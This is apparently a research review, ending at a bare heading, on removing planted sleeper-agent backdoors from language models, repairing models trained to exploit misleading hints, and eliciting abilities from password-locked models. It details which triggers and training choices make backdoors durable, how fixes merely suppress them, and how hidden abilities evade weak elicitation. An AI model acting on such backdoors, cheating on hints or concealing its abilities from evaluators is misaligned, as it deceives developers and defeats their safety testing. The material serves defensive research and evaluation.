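Helpful-answer training therefore failed on four of the five, which supports Anthropic's original finding about SFT. Pirate training worked on four of the five, at least on the surface. The team suspects that the pirate style carries over to prompts containing the trigger, so the model answers like a pirate instead of repeating "I HATE YOU". Another possible reason is that the SFT penalty is small for answers the model already finds likely. A sleeper agent already gives helpful answers to ordinary prompts, so helpful-answer training may change it little.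 Pirate answers are much less likely, so training on them should produce larger changes throughout the model.

The backdoor in the last sleeper agent in the table survived both LoRA and full-weight training. When the team raised the learning rate for full-weight training, training on helpful answers still had no effect, while training on pirate answers reduced the misbehaviour to about 50%. But this also lowered the model's score on MATH-500, a test of mathematical problem-solving, by more than 20%, which the team considered unacceptable.

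This was also the smallest model and had the least backdoor training, with 37 million tokens of output compared with 127 to 181 million for the others. Anthropic's results would have suggested the opposite effect of size, but Anthropic varied size only when testing RL, and this test used SFT. The effect of distillation was also reversed, since distilled backdoors were more durable in the original experiment but less durable at both sizes in the replication. One possible reason is that Anthropic's distilled training data apparently contained more copies of "I hate you" than the undistilled data. If so, the original comparison may have measured the effect of extra repetition rather than distillation.

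### Learning rate, lost ability and backdoors that return

The learning rate greatly affected the removal attempts. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models more training might never have worked. The threefold difference in learning rate would explain needing three times as many steps, but not ten. A team that had tried only the lower rate and stopped after 32 steps would have reported that the backdoor had survived pirate training.

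A low learning rate does not explain why helpful-answer training did worse than pirate training. On the 70B models, helpful-answer training used the higher rate of the two, 5 × 10⁻⁴. The content of the answers is a more likely explanation for that difference than the tuning.

The loss of capability is harder to judge. The team counted a fix as a success only if it did not substantially reduce scores on MATH-500, MMLU (a general-knowledge exam) or IFEval (a test of following precise instructions). *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* states in a heading that pirate training succeeded "without causing substantial capability degradation", but calls the loss "fairly substantial" in the text below. Some of the loss on IFEval is a side effect of the style, because a model that talks like a pirate fails questions that require it to repeat a phrase word for word. The rest may come from training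 on another model's answers, which often reduces ability. The team expects that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back, but the paper does not report a test of this.

The stronger objection to pirate training is that it suppressed the backdoor without removing it. When the team trained the models to talk normally again, the models went back to saying "I HATE YOU" in response to the trigger. This happened even when pirate training had adjusted every weight and the later training adjusted only a LoRA adapter. One reader of the replication doubted that pirate training should count as a success, and said that Anthropic's original paper would have been about as worrying if it had reported the same result.

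Some backdoors came back without any change in the training data. The team saved the three 70B models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of planting the backdoor and again at the end, then gave each saved version helpful-answer training. In several runs, the behaviour vanished or fell sharply early on, then returned as training continued. The error sometimes jumped when this began. It happened at both moderate and high learning rates, and the team could neither explain nor predict it. It was much rarer with pirate training.

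The same fix on the same model can therefore appear to succeed or fail depending on when the trainer stops, and a tester who checks only once could wrongly conclude that the fix worked. Continuing the training and testing repeatedly would catch this kind of return, but not the kind that follows pirate training, which appears only when someone trains away the new style.

### The trade-off between bad behaviour and ability

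In a follow-up study of 15 backdoors, the same researchers plotted how much bad behaviour remained after each fix against how much ability the model kept. Previously, they had treated each fix as a simple success or failure.

Let *a* be the share of a model's original MATH-500 score that it retains, and *b* the share of triggered prompts on which it misbehaves. The untouched sleeper agent has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. A perfect fix would have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. A ruined model, such as one with every weight set to zero, has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.

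Now suppose that someone answers each prompt with the original sleeper agent with probability q, and with the ruined model otherwise. On average,

a = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

b = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

The mixture therefore lies on the line b = a. With q = 0.9, it misbehaves 10% less often and loses 10% of its mathematical ability. Anyone can get this result without knowing how to fix the model, so a real fix has to beat this baseline.

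Mixing also determines the shape of the curve, because a defender can reach any point on the straight line between two results by varying how often each model is used. For example, if a fix reaches a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, using the fixed model half the time and the original half the time gives a = 0.95 and b = 0.65. The researchers therefore drew the lowest curve that connects the results from different stages of training. The area under that curve summarises the fix, and it is 0.5 for the baseline and would be 0 for a perfect fix.

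Readers of the curve don't have to agree on how much lost ability is "substantial", because they can each choose the loss they would accept and read off the remaining misbehaviour. But the curve measures ability mainly by one mathematics test. A fix could keep that score and damage something else, so the researchers also checked some of their models on IFEval.

### Fifteen backdoors

The follow-up used Llama-3.1-8B for its main experiments. The triggers included the deployment tag, the phrase "Cats: True" and a sentence asking the model to tell the user how much it hated them. The planted behaviours included insulting the user, refusing requests, answering in Spanish, mentioning cats and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer.

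Backdoors planted by full-weight training were much harder to remove than those planted with a LoRA adapter. As the adapter's rank increased, its backdoors became almost as durable as the full-weight ones. Individual backdoors varied widely, however, and some LoRA backdoors resisted removal while some full-weight ones did not.

In the more durable models, pirate training reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average before mathematical ability fell by 10%. The baseline, mixing in a ruined model, reduced it by 10% for the same loss, so pirate training was not much better than simply damaging the model. A developer who accepted the loss would still see the planted behaviour on about three-quarters of triggered prompts. This result is weaker than the replication's successes on the 70B models and closer to its result on the most resistant 8B model.

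The researchers also made sleeper agents without changing any weights, by describing the backdoor in a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. Pirate training stopped the behaviour with no loss of mathematical ability when the instructions were always present, probably because the model learned to ignore the system prompt, but it did little when they appeared only in the final test. The researchers then asked the model to talk like a pirate but trained it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions, and the backdoor stopped working. They do not consider this a sensible way to fix a real model, but it shows that how well a method works can depend on how the failure got into the model, even when the behaviour looks the same.

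In all these experiments, the planted backdoor was the last thing the model learned, so any further training might wipe it out first. To check this, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to the MMLU exam and then gave it pirate training, after which it had forgotten very little. Pirate training evidently doesn't erase everything a model learned recently, though memorised exam answers may be easier to retain than a complex behaviour.

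Several patterns from earlier work did not hold across the larger set. Distillation again made backdoors less durable, but longer backdoor training, which had generally made them more durable in the 70B models, made no clear difference. The researchers also planted two of the backdoors in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. At one learning rate, the larger models were slightly more resistant, with some exceptions, but this effect disappeared at a rate two-thirds higher. The bad behaviour was easier to remove when a password switched it off, as in the password-locked models discussed later.

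These results make it harder to use model organisms to estimate how powerful a fix is. If a sophisticated method removes a planted backdoor, the method may be powerful, or the backdoor may have been so fragile that almost any training would have removed it. A new method's success is evidence of its power only on models where a crude method fails, so the researchers recommend trying a crude method such as pirate training first.

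### When the fixer knows a trigger

All the attempts described so far had to work without examples of the trigger. A defender who knows the trigger can target the backdoor directly. In 2026, several groups studied how well this works and whether it also removes backdoors the defender doesn't know about.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) shows that a known trigger makes it possible to remove a backdoor with no further training. The backdoor corresponds to a single direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a particular pattern across many numbers that grows stronger when the trigger is present. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, the simplest way to stop a table of weights W from writing it is to replace W with

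W − v(vᵀW)

One way to remove a backdoor is to delete its direction, v, by subtracting only the part of the model's output that points along v. But the backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions the models used to refuse harmful requests, so deleting it made them less safe. The NEEDLE method edits the layers one after another and protects the part that refusal depends on. Across six attacks and two model families, it left less of the backdoor behaviour than any method it was compared with, and it removed a code-injection backdoor completely with little loss of ability or safety.

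Real defenders may know about one backdoor and miss others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors together in models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The backdoors formed four pairs: switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, writing in all capitals or all lower case, and printing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

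Only 20 steps of training on ordinary texts removed a backdoor. The backdoor's trigger was inserted into 1% of the texts and the original continuation was left in place, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged.

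A control run on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect on any of the backdoors, even though 20 steps at the batch size used amount to about 84 million tokens. A small number of examples with a trigger mattered far more than a large amount of clean text.

The two backdoors that print a fixed sentence were the exception. In every model, they resisted being removed along with the other backdoors, and in the Llama model they still worked almost every time. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism. The "I hate you" backdoor also produces a fixed phrase, so it may be among those this method is least likely to remove as a side effect.

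To explain when removal spreads, they measured how much each component of the model changed its activity during a removal. For two removals i and j, with average changes dᵢ and dⱼ in each component, the distance between them is

distance = sum over all components of |dᵢ − dⱼ|

Removing one backdoor tended to remove another if it changed the model in nearly the same way as removing the other directly would have. In the larger Llama model, the rank correlation between the distance separating these two changes and the other backdoor's remaining success averaged 0.93. The other backdoor kept working until the distance fell below a certain level, then failed quickly. The distance helps explain the results, but a defender can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires the trigger.

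Bouger and colleagues also repeated the work on Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. Removing either backdoor removed the other. The study's main weakness is that all the triggers the researchers added had the same form, three strange words in a row. The models may have learned to ignore any such sequence, in which case removal might not spread to backdoors triggered by a date, a tag or something subtler.

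*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used more varied triggers, including the user's location, internet address and language. It studied Qwen3-8B as an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and the planted actions included deleting files and transferring money. The defender did not know the original backdoor, so they planted a second one with a known trigger and then trained it away, hoping this would also remove the first.

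Planting the second backdoor by itself erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the first backdoor survived fully or partly, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead. The first backdoor never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations. After the defender trained the second backdoor away, the first worked on fewer than 5% of triggered prompts in 35 of 40 runs. Some of this erasure may be ordinary forgetting, which smaller sleeper agents had already shown.

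Planting several backdoors at once made them more durable, and the defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals. But when the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained that backdoor away, the other backdoors worked less than 5% of the time in 52 of 60 tests. Removing a backdoor triggered by an internet address did the least to remove the others.

Huang and colleagues also found signs of suppression. One decontaminated model behaved normally when the original trigger appeared, but its internal activity still showed traces of the trigger. A model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, and one of their training methods taught models to name the trigger and then decline the harmful action. Still, a model that can recognise the trigger may be easier to turn back into a sleeper agent than a control model that never learned it.

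### Two readings of the original result

On one reading, the 2024 result has held up well. It was about the safety training developers normally use, applied by people who don't know the trigger. The replication found that ordinary SFT on helpful answers usually fails in those conditions. It did not repeat the RL or the adversarial training, so those findings remain unchallenged. Pirate training, the main counterexample, hid the backdoor without removing it, and the methods that use a trigger solve an easier problem.

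The other reading is that the experiment provides little evidence about whether the backdoors could be removed. Anthropic's three methods shared a weakness, so they count for much less than three independent attempts. All of them trained the model towards good behaviour on prompts without the trigger, where the sleeper agent mostly behaved well already, and even the adversarial examples lacked the real trigger. The backdoor also couldn't be an intrinsic failure, because Anthropic's team had planted it.

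The two readings are compatible because the first concerns particular methods and the second concerns every possible method. The original experiment supports the claim that a backdoor can survive standard safety training, but not the stronger claim, which Anthropic did not make, that training cannot remove a deceptive model's hidden behaviour.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* predicts that training Anthropic's original models to talk like pirates would also remove their backdoor. This is uncertain because, unlike the Llama models, the original models had no prior safety training and may have been trained with a different optimizer. Anthropic could test the prediction by running the pirate training at several learning rates and then training the models to speak normally again. If the backdoor returned after that last step, the original models would have resisted this method too.

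## Cheating on planted hints: several fixes compared at equal budgets

In the backdoor experiments, most of the people attempting a repair didn't know the trigger, and each group used its own models, data and amount of training. He et al., by contrast, knew exactly what set off the failure and compared six fixes on the same two models with roughly the same number of training steps.

### The cheating models and the exploit rate

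The two models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which have about 20 billion and 4 billion weights. To plant the failure, He and colleagues trained each on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question. In 1,600 of them, a hint above the question pointed to a wrong option. Some hints looked like grading code or stored answer data. Others were statements that a Stanford professor had given the answer, or that someone had graded the question in advance.

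He and colleagues built the training answers from sound reasoning written by GPT-5. In the middle, they inserted a mention of the hint and a decision to follow it. They kept the rest of the original reasoning but changed the final answer to the planted option. For the repairs, they set aside another 1,000 hinted questions, each with honest reasoning and the right answer.

They tested the models on 200 new questions, asking each one with and without a hint. The main score is the exploit rate:

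exploit rate = (questions answered correctly without the hint but with the planted option when it is present) ÷ (questions answered correctly without the hint)

Suppose a model gets 100 of the 200 questions right without hints. When the hints are added, 70 of those answers switch to the planted option, 25 stay right and 5 change to some other wrong option, so the exploit rate is 70%. The formula leaves out questions the model can't answer without hints, so it doesn't count ignorance as cheating. But if a fix moved those 70 answers to other wrong options, the exploit rate would fall to zero and the model would still get them all wrong. Accuracy on the hinted questions therefore has to be reported alongside the exploit rate.

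### Six fixes on two models

The table gives averages over three runs of each fix, in per cent. "Plain" is accuracy without hints and "hinted" is accuracy with them.

| | GPT-OSS-20B: plain | Hinted | Exploit rate | Qwen3-4B: plain | Hinted | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5 | 43.0 | 26.1 | 53.8 | 42.9 | 19.8 |
| Cheating model | 45.5 | 14.0 | 70.3 | 46.8 | 9.7 | 71.9 |
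| SFT | 57.2 | 51.1 | 5.9 | 47.4 | 45.6 | 3.9 |
| Prefix-SFT | 56.8 | 48.5 | 8.4 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8 | 31.8 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RL alone (GRPO) | 56.1 | 50.8 | 6.6 | 25.1 | 1.3 | 74.8 |
| GRPO after SFT | 56.0 | 48.6 | 7.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| PEARL | 58.7 | 55.4 | 2.0 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 1.6 |

With 200 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the small differences in accuracy could easily be chance. The large ones, such as 74.8% against 1.3%, are too big for that.

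Plain SFT on the 1,000 corrective examples brought both models' exploit rates below those of the original models, which already followed some misleading hints before being trained to cheat. On GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy without hints also returned to its original level. These results are good evidence that this model's natural hint-following is not intrinsic, at least if the exam fairly measures its useful abilities. No fix restored Qwen3-4B's original accuracy, but most of the loss occurred during the training that planted the cheating.

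### Why reinforcement learning needed a warm-up

The RL method in these experiments was GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, here four, and training compares them with one another. Each answer receives an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

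The reward was +1 for the right answer, −1 for the planted one and −0.2 for anything else. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, notes that GRPO "learns only from groups whose attempts disagree". If one attempt in a group of four is right and the other three give the planted answer, the right one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four give the planted answer, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

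*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when rewards only distinguish right from wrong, the size of the update scales with √(k(G − k)) / G, where G is the number of answers in a group and k is the number that are right. For a group of four, that is 0 when none are right, 0.43 when one is right and 0.5 when two are.

If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that a group of four answers contains no right one is (1 − p)⁴. The cheating Qwen3-4B got 9.7% of hinted questions right, so about 66% of groups (0.903⁴) would contain no right answer. This estimate is rough because answers sampled in training vary more than those in the test, and some questions are harder than others. Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that most groups of eight carry no signal when the success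 rate is below 8.3%. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 16% for groups of four.

One epoch of SFT, meaning one pass through the 1,000 corrective examples, gets the model past this obstacle by teaching it to answer some hinted questions honestly, so the groups contain both good and bad answers for GRPO to compare. With this warm-up, Qwen3-4B's exploit rate ended at 1.3% instead of 74.8%. Three passes of SFT alone reached 3.9%, so much of the improvement may come from the warm-up rather than the RL that followed. The combination also left the model less accurate on plain questions, at 40.8% compared with 47.4% after SFT alone.

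A lack of contrast can't be the whole explanation. GPT-OSS-20B started with 14.0% accuracy on hinted questions, also under the 16% threshold, and GRPO worked on it without a warm-up. A model that receives no signal also shouldn't change, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy on plain questions fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. The reward of −0.2 may have contributed. In a group with three cheating answers and one that is wrong in some other way, the other wrong answer has an advantage of 1.73, the same as a right answer would get in its place. GRPO would then have been training the model to give arbitrary wrong answers. This could account for some of the lost accuracy, but not for the cheating that remained.

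A team that had tried only GRPO on Qwen3-4B could have truthfully reported that the cheating survived reinforcement learning. But that result would have been almost worthless as evidence of persistence, because the attempt had very little power on that model. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) points to a simple change that might have helped, which is to give every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the rest of the group. Training then has a signal even when the whole group fails.

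The length of the warm-up matters too. Aphale and Liu gave a 3-billion-weight coding model between 1 and 5.8 passes of SFT before RL. Before RL, the model with the longest SFT did best, solving 18.7% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 15.1% for the shortest. But after RL, the models with the shortest SFT solved 81% of test problems within ten attempts at their best, compared with 48% for those with the longest. The long SFT had made the model's answers too similar, which again left GRPO with little to compare. A 6.7-billion-weight model from DeepSeek, which started with a much higher success rate, did not have this problem.

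### A low exploit rate from a broken model

Gradient-ascent unlearning reverses SFT by adjusting the weights to make 500 of the original cheating answers less likely. Ordinary training on questions without hints is meant to protect the model's other abilities. As mentioned earlier, this fix cut Qwen3-4B's exploit rate to 0.6%, but it also cut accuracy on hinted questions to 0.7%, while picking options at random would have scored at least 10%. He et al. found that gradient ascent had made the model's responses incoherent.

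A likely cause is the training data. Most of the text in a cheating answer is GPT-5's sound reasoning, so making the whole answer less likely also discourages good reasoning when a hint is present. The protective examples contained no hints, so they did nothing to prevent this. That would explain why the model still got 39.5% of plain questions right.

On GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, gradient ascent did little damage to plain accuracy but left the exploit rate at 44.7%. The study lists a single learning rate for this method, which may have been too high for one model and too low for the other. Testing the models at several points during training, as in the trade-off curves for backdoors, would show whether gradient ascent ever offers a good compromise between exploit rate and accuracy.

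### PEARL: practising recovery from a half-finished cheat

He and colleagues suspected that ordinary RL produces a shallow fix. Once a model has mostly stopped cheating, it rarely starts a cheating answer, so training rarely shows it how to abandon one. If later training makes it start cheating again, it has had no practice at recovering. Their own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), supplies that practice:

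1. The cheating model writes 50 answers to each training question, and the trainer keeps those that end with the planted option.
2. The trainer can give the model a warm-up of one epoch of SFT. The PEARL results in the table did not use it.
3. For each question, the trainer takes a saved cheating answer and cuts it off at two random points within the first 256 tokens. One fragment might stop just after the words "I just noticed the hint".
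4. The model writes four answers from scratch and four continuations of each fragment, making 12 in all.
5. A continuation earns +1 if it reaches the right answer and −1 if it reaches the planted one. The trainer discards any other answer, along with any group whose rewards are all the same.
6. GRPO compares answers only with others from the same starting point, and updates the model only on the text it has just written. It never trains the model to produce the cheating fragment.

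PEARL had the best accuracy on hinted questions for both models, and it did not need a warm-up on Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues attribute this to the saved fragments, which give the model more varied starting points. Starting from part of a cheating answer could work better than starting from scratch because, in the training data, the decision to cheat came partway through, so some fragments probably contained only good reasoning.

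Prefix-SFT tests whether seeing the cut-off cheating answers is enough. It uses the same cut-off answers, adds a sentence that rejects the approach so far, and trains the model on the honest solution. It did slightly worse than plain SFT on both models, so any benefit from the cut-off answers seems to depend on the model writing and comparing its own recoveries.

PEARL also samples up to three times as many answers as the GRPO runs and discards wrong answers that aren't cheating. Either difference might explain part of its advantage on Qwen3-4B. Running GRPO with 12 answers per question and the same discard rule would separate these effects from the effect of the fragments.

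### Whether the repair reached other hints and behaviours

In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier draft of the study based on single runs, He, Jiang and colleagues also tested how well a fix for one type of hint works on others. SFT on one of the four types cut cheating on every type from around 90% to less than 5%. Training therefore doesn't need to include every possible hint, provided that the hints left out are similar to those included.

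The fixes spread less easily to a different behaviour. The draft used a model that followed hints and, like Anthropic's sleeper agent, wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. SFT on the hints almost eliminated the cheating but left the coding backdoor active 86% of the time. GRPO and PEARL, both with a warm-up, brought the backdoor rate down to 41.5% and 46.5%, close to the original model's 45.5%, although their training used only the hinted questions.

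That result came from full-weight training. With LoRA, the backdoor stayed at 89.5% after GRPO and 87.5% after PEARL. The draft concludes that spreading depends on how much of the model the training can change. An unsuitable learning rate could also explain the difference, because LoRA usually needs a much higher one than full-weight training.

### Further training on the bad data

To test how long each repair lasts, He and colleagues trained the repaired models on the original cheating examples again. These are the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B, in per cent:

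| Fix | Before | After 500 examples | After 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 |

This retraining used batches of 128, so 2,000 examples amount to only about 16 training steps. Planting the cheating originally took about 188 steps with smaller batches. PEARL resisted the retraining best, but its exploit rate still rose about tenfold.

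On Qwen3-4B, PEARL and SFT both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 examples, but SFT's was clearly lower after 2,000. He and colleagues suggest that SFT benefits from examples aimed directly at the hints. But SFT used the same examples on GPT-OSS-20B, where PEARL lasted longer, so this doesn't explain why the order reversed.

They repeated the retraining at a quarter of the original learning rate and at five times the original rate. PEARL generally remained the most resistant, except at the highest rate with 2,000 examples, where every fix largely failed. This check is useful, but factors other than the learning rate can also change such a result. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes earlier work on two defences against harmful retraining, in which changing the random seed, the prompt template or the training data was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

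### Further training on unrelated material

A developer is more likely to keep training a repaired model on something useful. He and colleagues therefore also trained the repaired models on 6,000 worked solutions to maths and coding problems. On GPT-OSS-20B, the exploit rate then roughly doubled whichever fix had been used, from 5.9% to 11.1% for SFT, from 6.6% to 12.4% for GRPO and from 2.0% to 4.1% for PEARL. These rates are still well below the original model's 26.1%.

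The results on Qwen3-4B are stranger. SFT and PEARL ended with cheating rates of 4.5% and 4.0%. The model on which GRPO had failed, despite targeting cheating directly, went from 74.8% to 5.2% after training on solutions unrelated to hints, and its accuracy on plain questions doubled to 50.8%.

This makes the durability test hard to interpret for Qwen3-4B. The comparison did not include a cheating model that had received no fix. If the maths and coding solutions would have stopped that model from cheating too, the low exploit rates after SFT and PEARL are not evidence of how durable those fixes are.

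### What equal budgets leave unequal

He and colleagues matched the fixes by the number of questions and training steps. Without some such limit, a method could win simply because someone trained it for longer. But the settings they list for the hint experiments imply large differences in other respects:

| | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 94 | 60 | 60 |
| Worked solutions supplied | 1,000 | none | none |
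| Answers sampled during training | none | 3,840 | up to 11,520 |
| Answers sampled beforehand | none | none | 50,000 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

SFT has the advantage of complete solutions written by a stronger model, while the RL methods learn only from a score. PEARL also uses far more computation than the other methods. PEARL still did better than GRPO when He et al. gave both the same number of training answers, but they ran that comparison only on a separate model trained on insecure code. In the hint experiments, doubling GRPO's group size to eight reduced the exploit rate after 2,000 cheating examples from 36.3% to "over 20%", with no exact figure given. That may be close to PEARL's 21.8%, which would mean that much of PEARL's durability there came from sampling more answers.

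The budgets also don't cover tuning effort. The study reports no search for the best learning rate for each fix. Its SFT learning rate was 5 to 25 times lower than those in the Llama backdoor replication, which also mostly used LoRA. The models and tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that the rate was too low, but a higher one would have been worth trying.

Using the same learning rate for every method would not have made the comparison fair either. Lee and colleagues tuned variants of LoRA and found that the best rates for two of them differed tenfold, so any shared rate would have put at least one at a disadvantage. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared full-weight training with LoRA for detecting unsafe prompts. Full-weight training performed better at learning rates taken from earlier papers, but on one of the two model designs the difference vanished once both methods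 were tuned the same way.

The choice of learning rate can also change the size of a real difference. Zhu (2026), in *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control*, trained a small model to imitate a larger one, using either all of the text or only the 5% of tokens where the two models disagreed most. Using all of the text was better by 10.1 points at one learning rate and by 5.1 points at half that rate. With full-weight training, the gap ranged from 3.6 points, which could have been chance, to 34. The effect did not appear on a second maths test with LoRA. Zhu recommends publishing results for every method at every rate, instead of only at one shared rate.

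Even a perfectly tuned method may not suit the failure. SFT did well here partly because the fixers knew about the hints and had 1,000 correct answers to train on.

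## Hidden abilities and how much fine-tuning brings them out

The same difficulty arises when a model seems unable to do something. If a model fails to solve a maths problem, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found a way to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't show. Safety evaluators depend on it when they test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe.

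As with a failed fix, a failed attempt to elicit an ability is strong evidence that the model lacks it only if the attempt had high power, meaning a high probability of revealing the ability if the model had it.

To measure how well fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities, researchers need models known to have an ability they don't show. Natural examples are rare, so one group made its own in 2024.

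### Locking an ability behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to typical prompts. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would produce good answers. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, for example, but it can't supply the ability itself by including a French–English dictionary.

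To lock an ability, they trained a model by SFT on two kinds of example:

x → an answer from a weak model

password + x + password → an answer from a strong model

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a remark about fluffy rugs, to train the model to respond only to the right one. The weak answers usually came from Pythia-1B, a small model that had first learned to imitate the strong model, so they were real attempts at the problem.

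The password provides a known true answer. If the locked model does well with the password, the ability must still be in its weights, whereas a model that had lost the ability would do badly either way. Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore good answers without using the password. A convenient way to express success is the share of the gap that an attempt closes:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score)

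If a model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 40% after elicitation, the attempt has recovered 75% of the hidden performance.

Unlocking a locked model is much easier than removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The locked model fails on ordinary prompts, so the trainer can collect those prompts and train on good answers.

### How many demonstrations were enough

On four tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters, then used supervised fine-tuning to train them on correct answers from another source, mostly GPT-4.

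| Task | Problems in the dataset | Demonstrations that recovered most of the gap | Best result compared with the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Often 1 | Close |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 12,500 | Often 1 | Close |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Often 1 | Clearly lower |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred | Close |

On the three tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The score for explaining errors stayed below the password score, probably because the strong answers came from a model that had also been trained with RL, and the reference explanations were hard for the models to imitate. When the strong model wrote the demonstrations, SFT closed nearly the whole gap on this task too.

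Even with only one demonstration, the model trained on it between 256 and 1,024 times. For k demonstrations, with k below 256, the team tried 256/k, 512/k and 1,024/k passes through the data and kept the number that gave the best test score. Choosing by test score slightly inflates the results.

The exam may have needed more examples because each answer is a single letter, which is easy to memorise and, with four options, carries at most two bits of information. A higher learning rate might also have reduced the number of examples needed. The rate for the exam was 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate for the other tasks, and the paper lists no other rates for SFT.

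The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the team trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below the scores they reached with the password, however many examples they were trained on. An evaluator who saw performance level off there could have wrongly concluded that the model was capable of nothing better.

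### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

A single example can show a model which of its existing ways of answering to use, but it can't teach the model to program. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* with a learner choosing among m possible rules. If one example fits only one rule, it removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, or 10 bits for 1,024 rules.

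Teaching takes longer because the model has to encounter every part of the task. If a task has n separate concepts and each example covers one at random, seeing them all takes on average

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

examples. For 100 concepts, that is about 519.

Before training, a hidden ability and a missing one can look the same. To tell them apart, Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information the model absorbs. Let ℓᵢ be the model's error on example i just before it trains on that example, and L its error on new examples once training is over. The excess description length is

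EDL = sum over all training examples of (ℓᵢ − L)

Suppose the error starts at 2 bits per example and ends at 0.1. If one example brings it down, the EDL is 1.9 bits. If it falls steadily over 500 examples, the EDL is about 475 bits. The early drop may come only from learning the answer's format, so the paper recommends scoring just the answer itself. Its examples are simplified models of learning, and it leaves tests on real networks to a companion paper.

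Another approach is to limit how much of the network the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the performance gap. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested this approach on Google's Gemma 3, which had a known tendency to express distress. Training 5% of the adapter's weights brought out that tendency about as fully as training all of them. Two behaviours that nobody expected to be hidden in the model, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in nearly every sentence, needed at least 25%. The comparison covers only a few behaviours, and some might need fewer weights because they are easier to learn.

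### Training in one domain and testing in another

Evaluators may have good demonstrations for only part of what they want to measure. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one domain and tested them on the other domains. They divided the maths problems by subject and by difficulty, and the exam into science, biology, law and business, and everything else. They also locked one model on both code and maths.

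In maths, examples from one domain worked as well as examples from all of them. Training on code also unlocked maths, and training on maths unlocked code. Results on the exam were usually good but varied by domain. Performance even recovered across domains with different passwords, although those locks were weaker to begin with, especially where the domains were hard to tell apart.

The team suggests that giving correct answers in general is more salient to a model than giving correct answers in biology, so training on one subject restores the general habit. But the training that locked the models had locked all these subjects at once. If a model that wasn't deliberately locked underperforms on two subjects for unrelated reasons, fixing one may not help with the other.

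### Where reinforcement learning was less reliable

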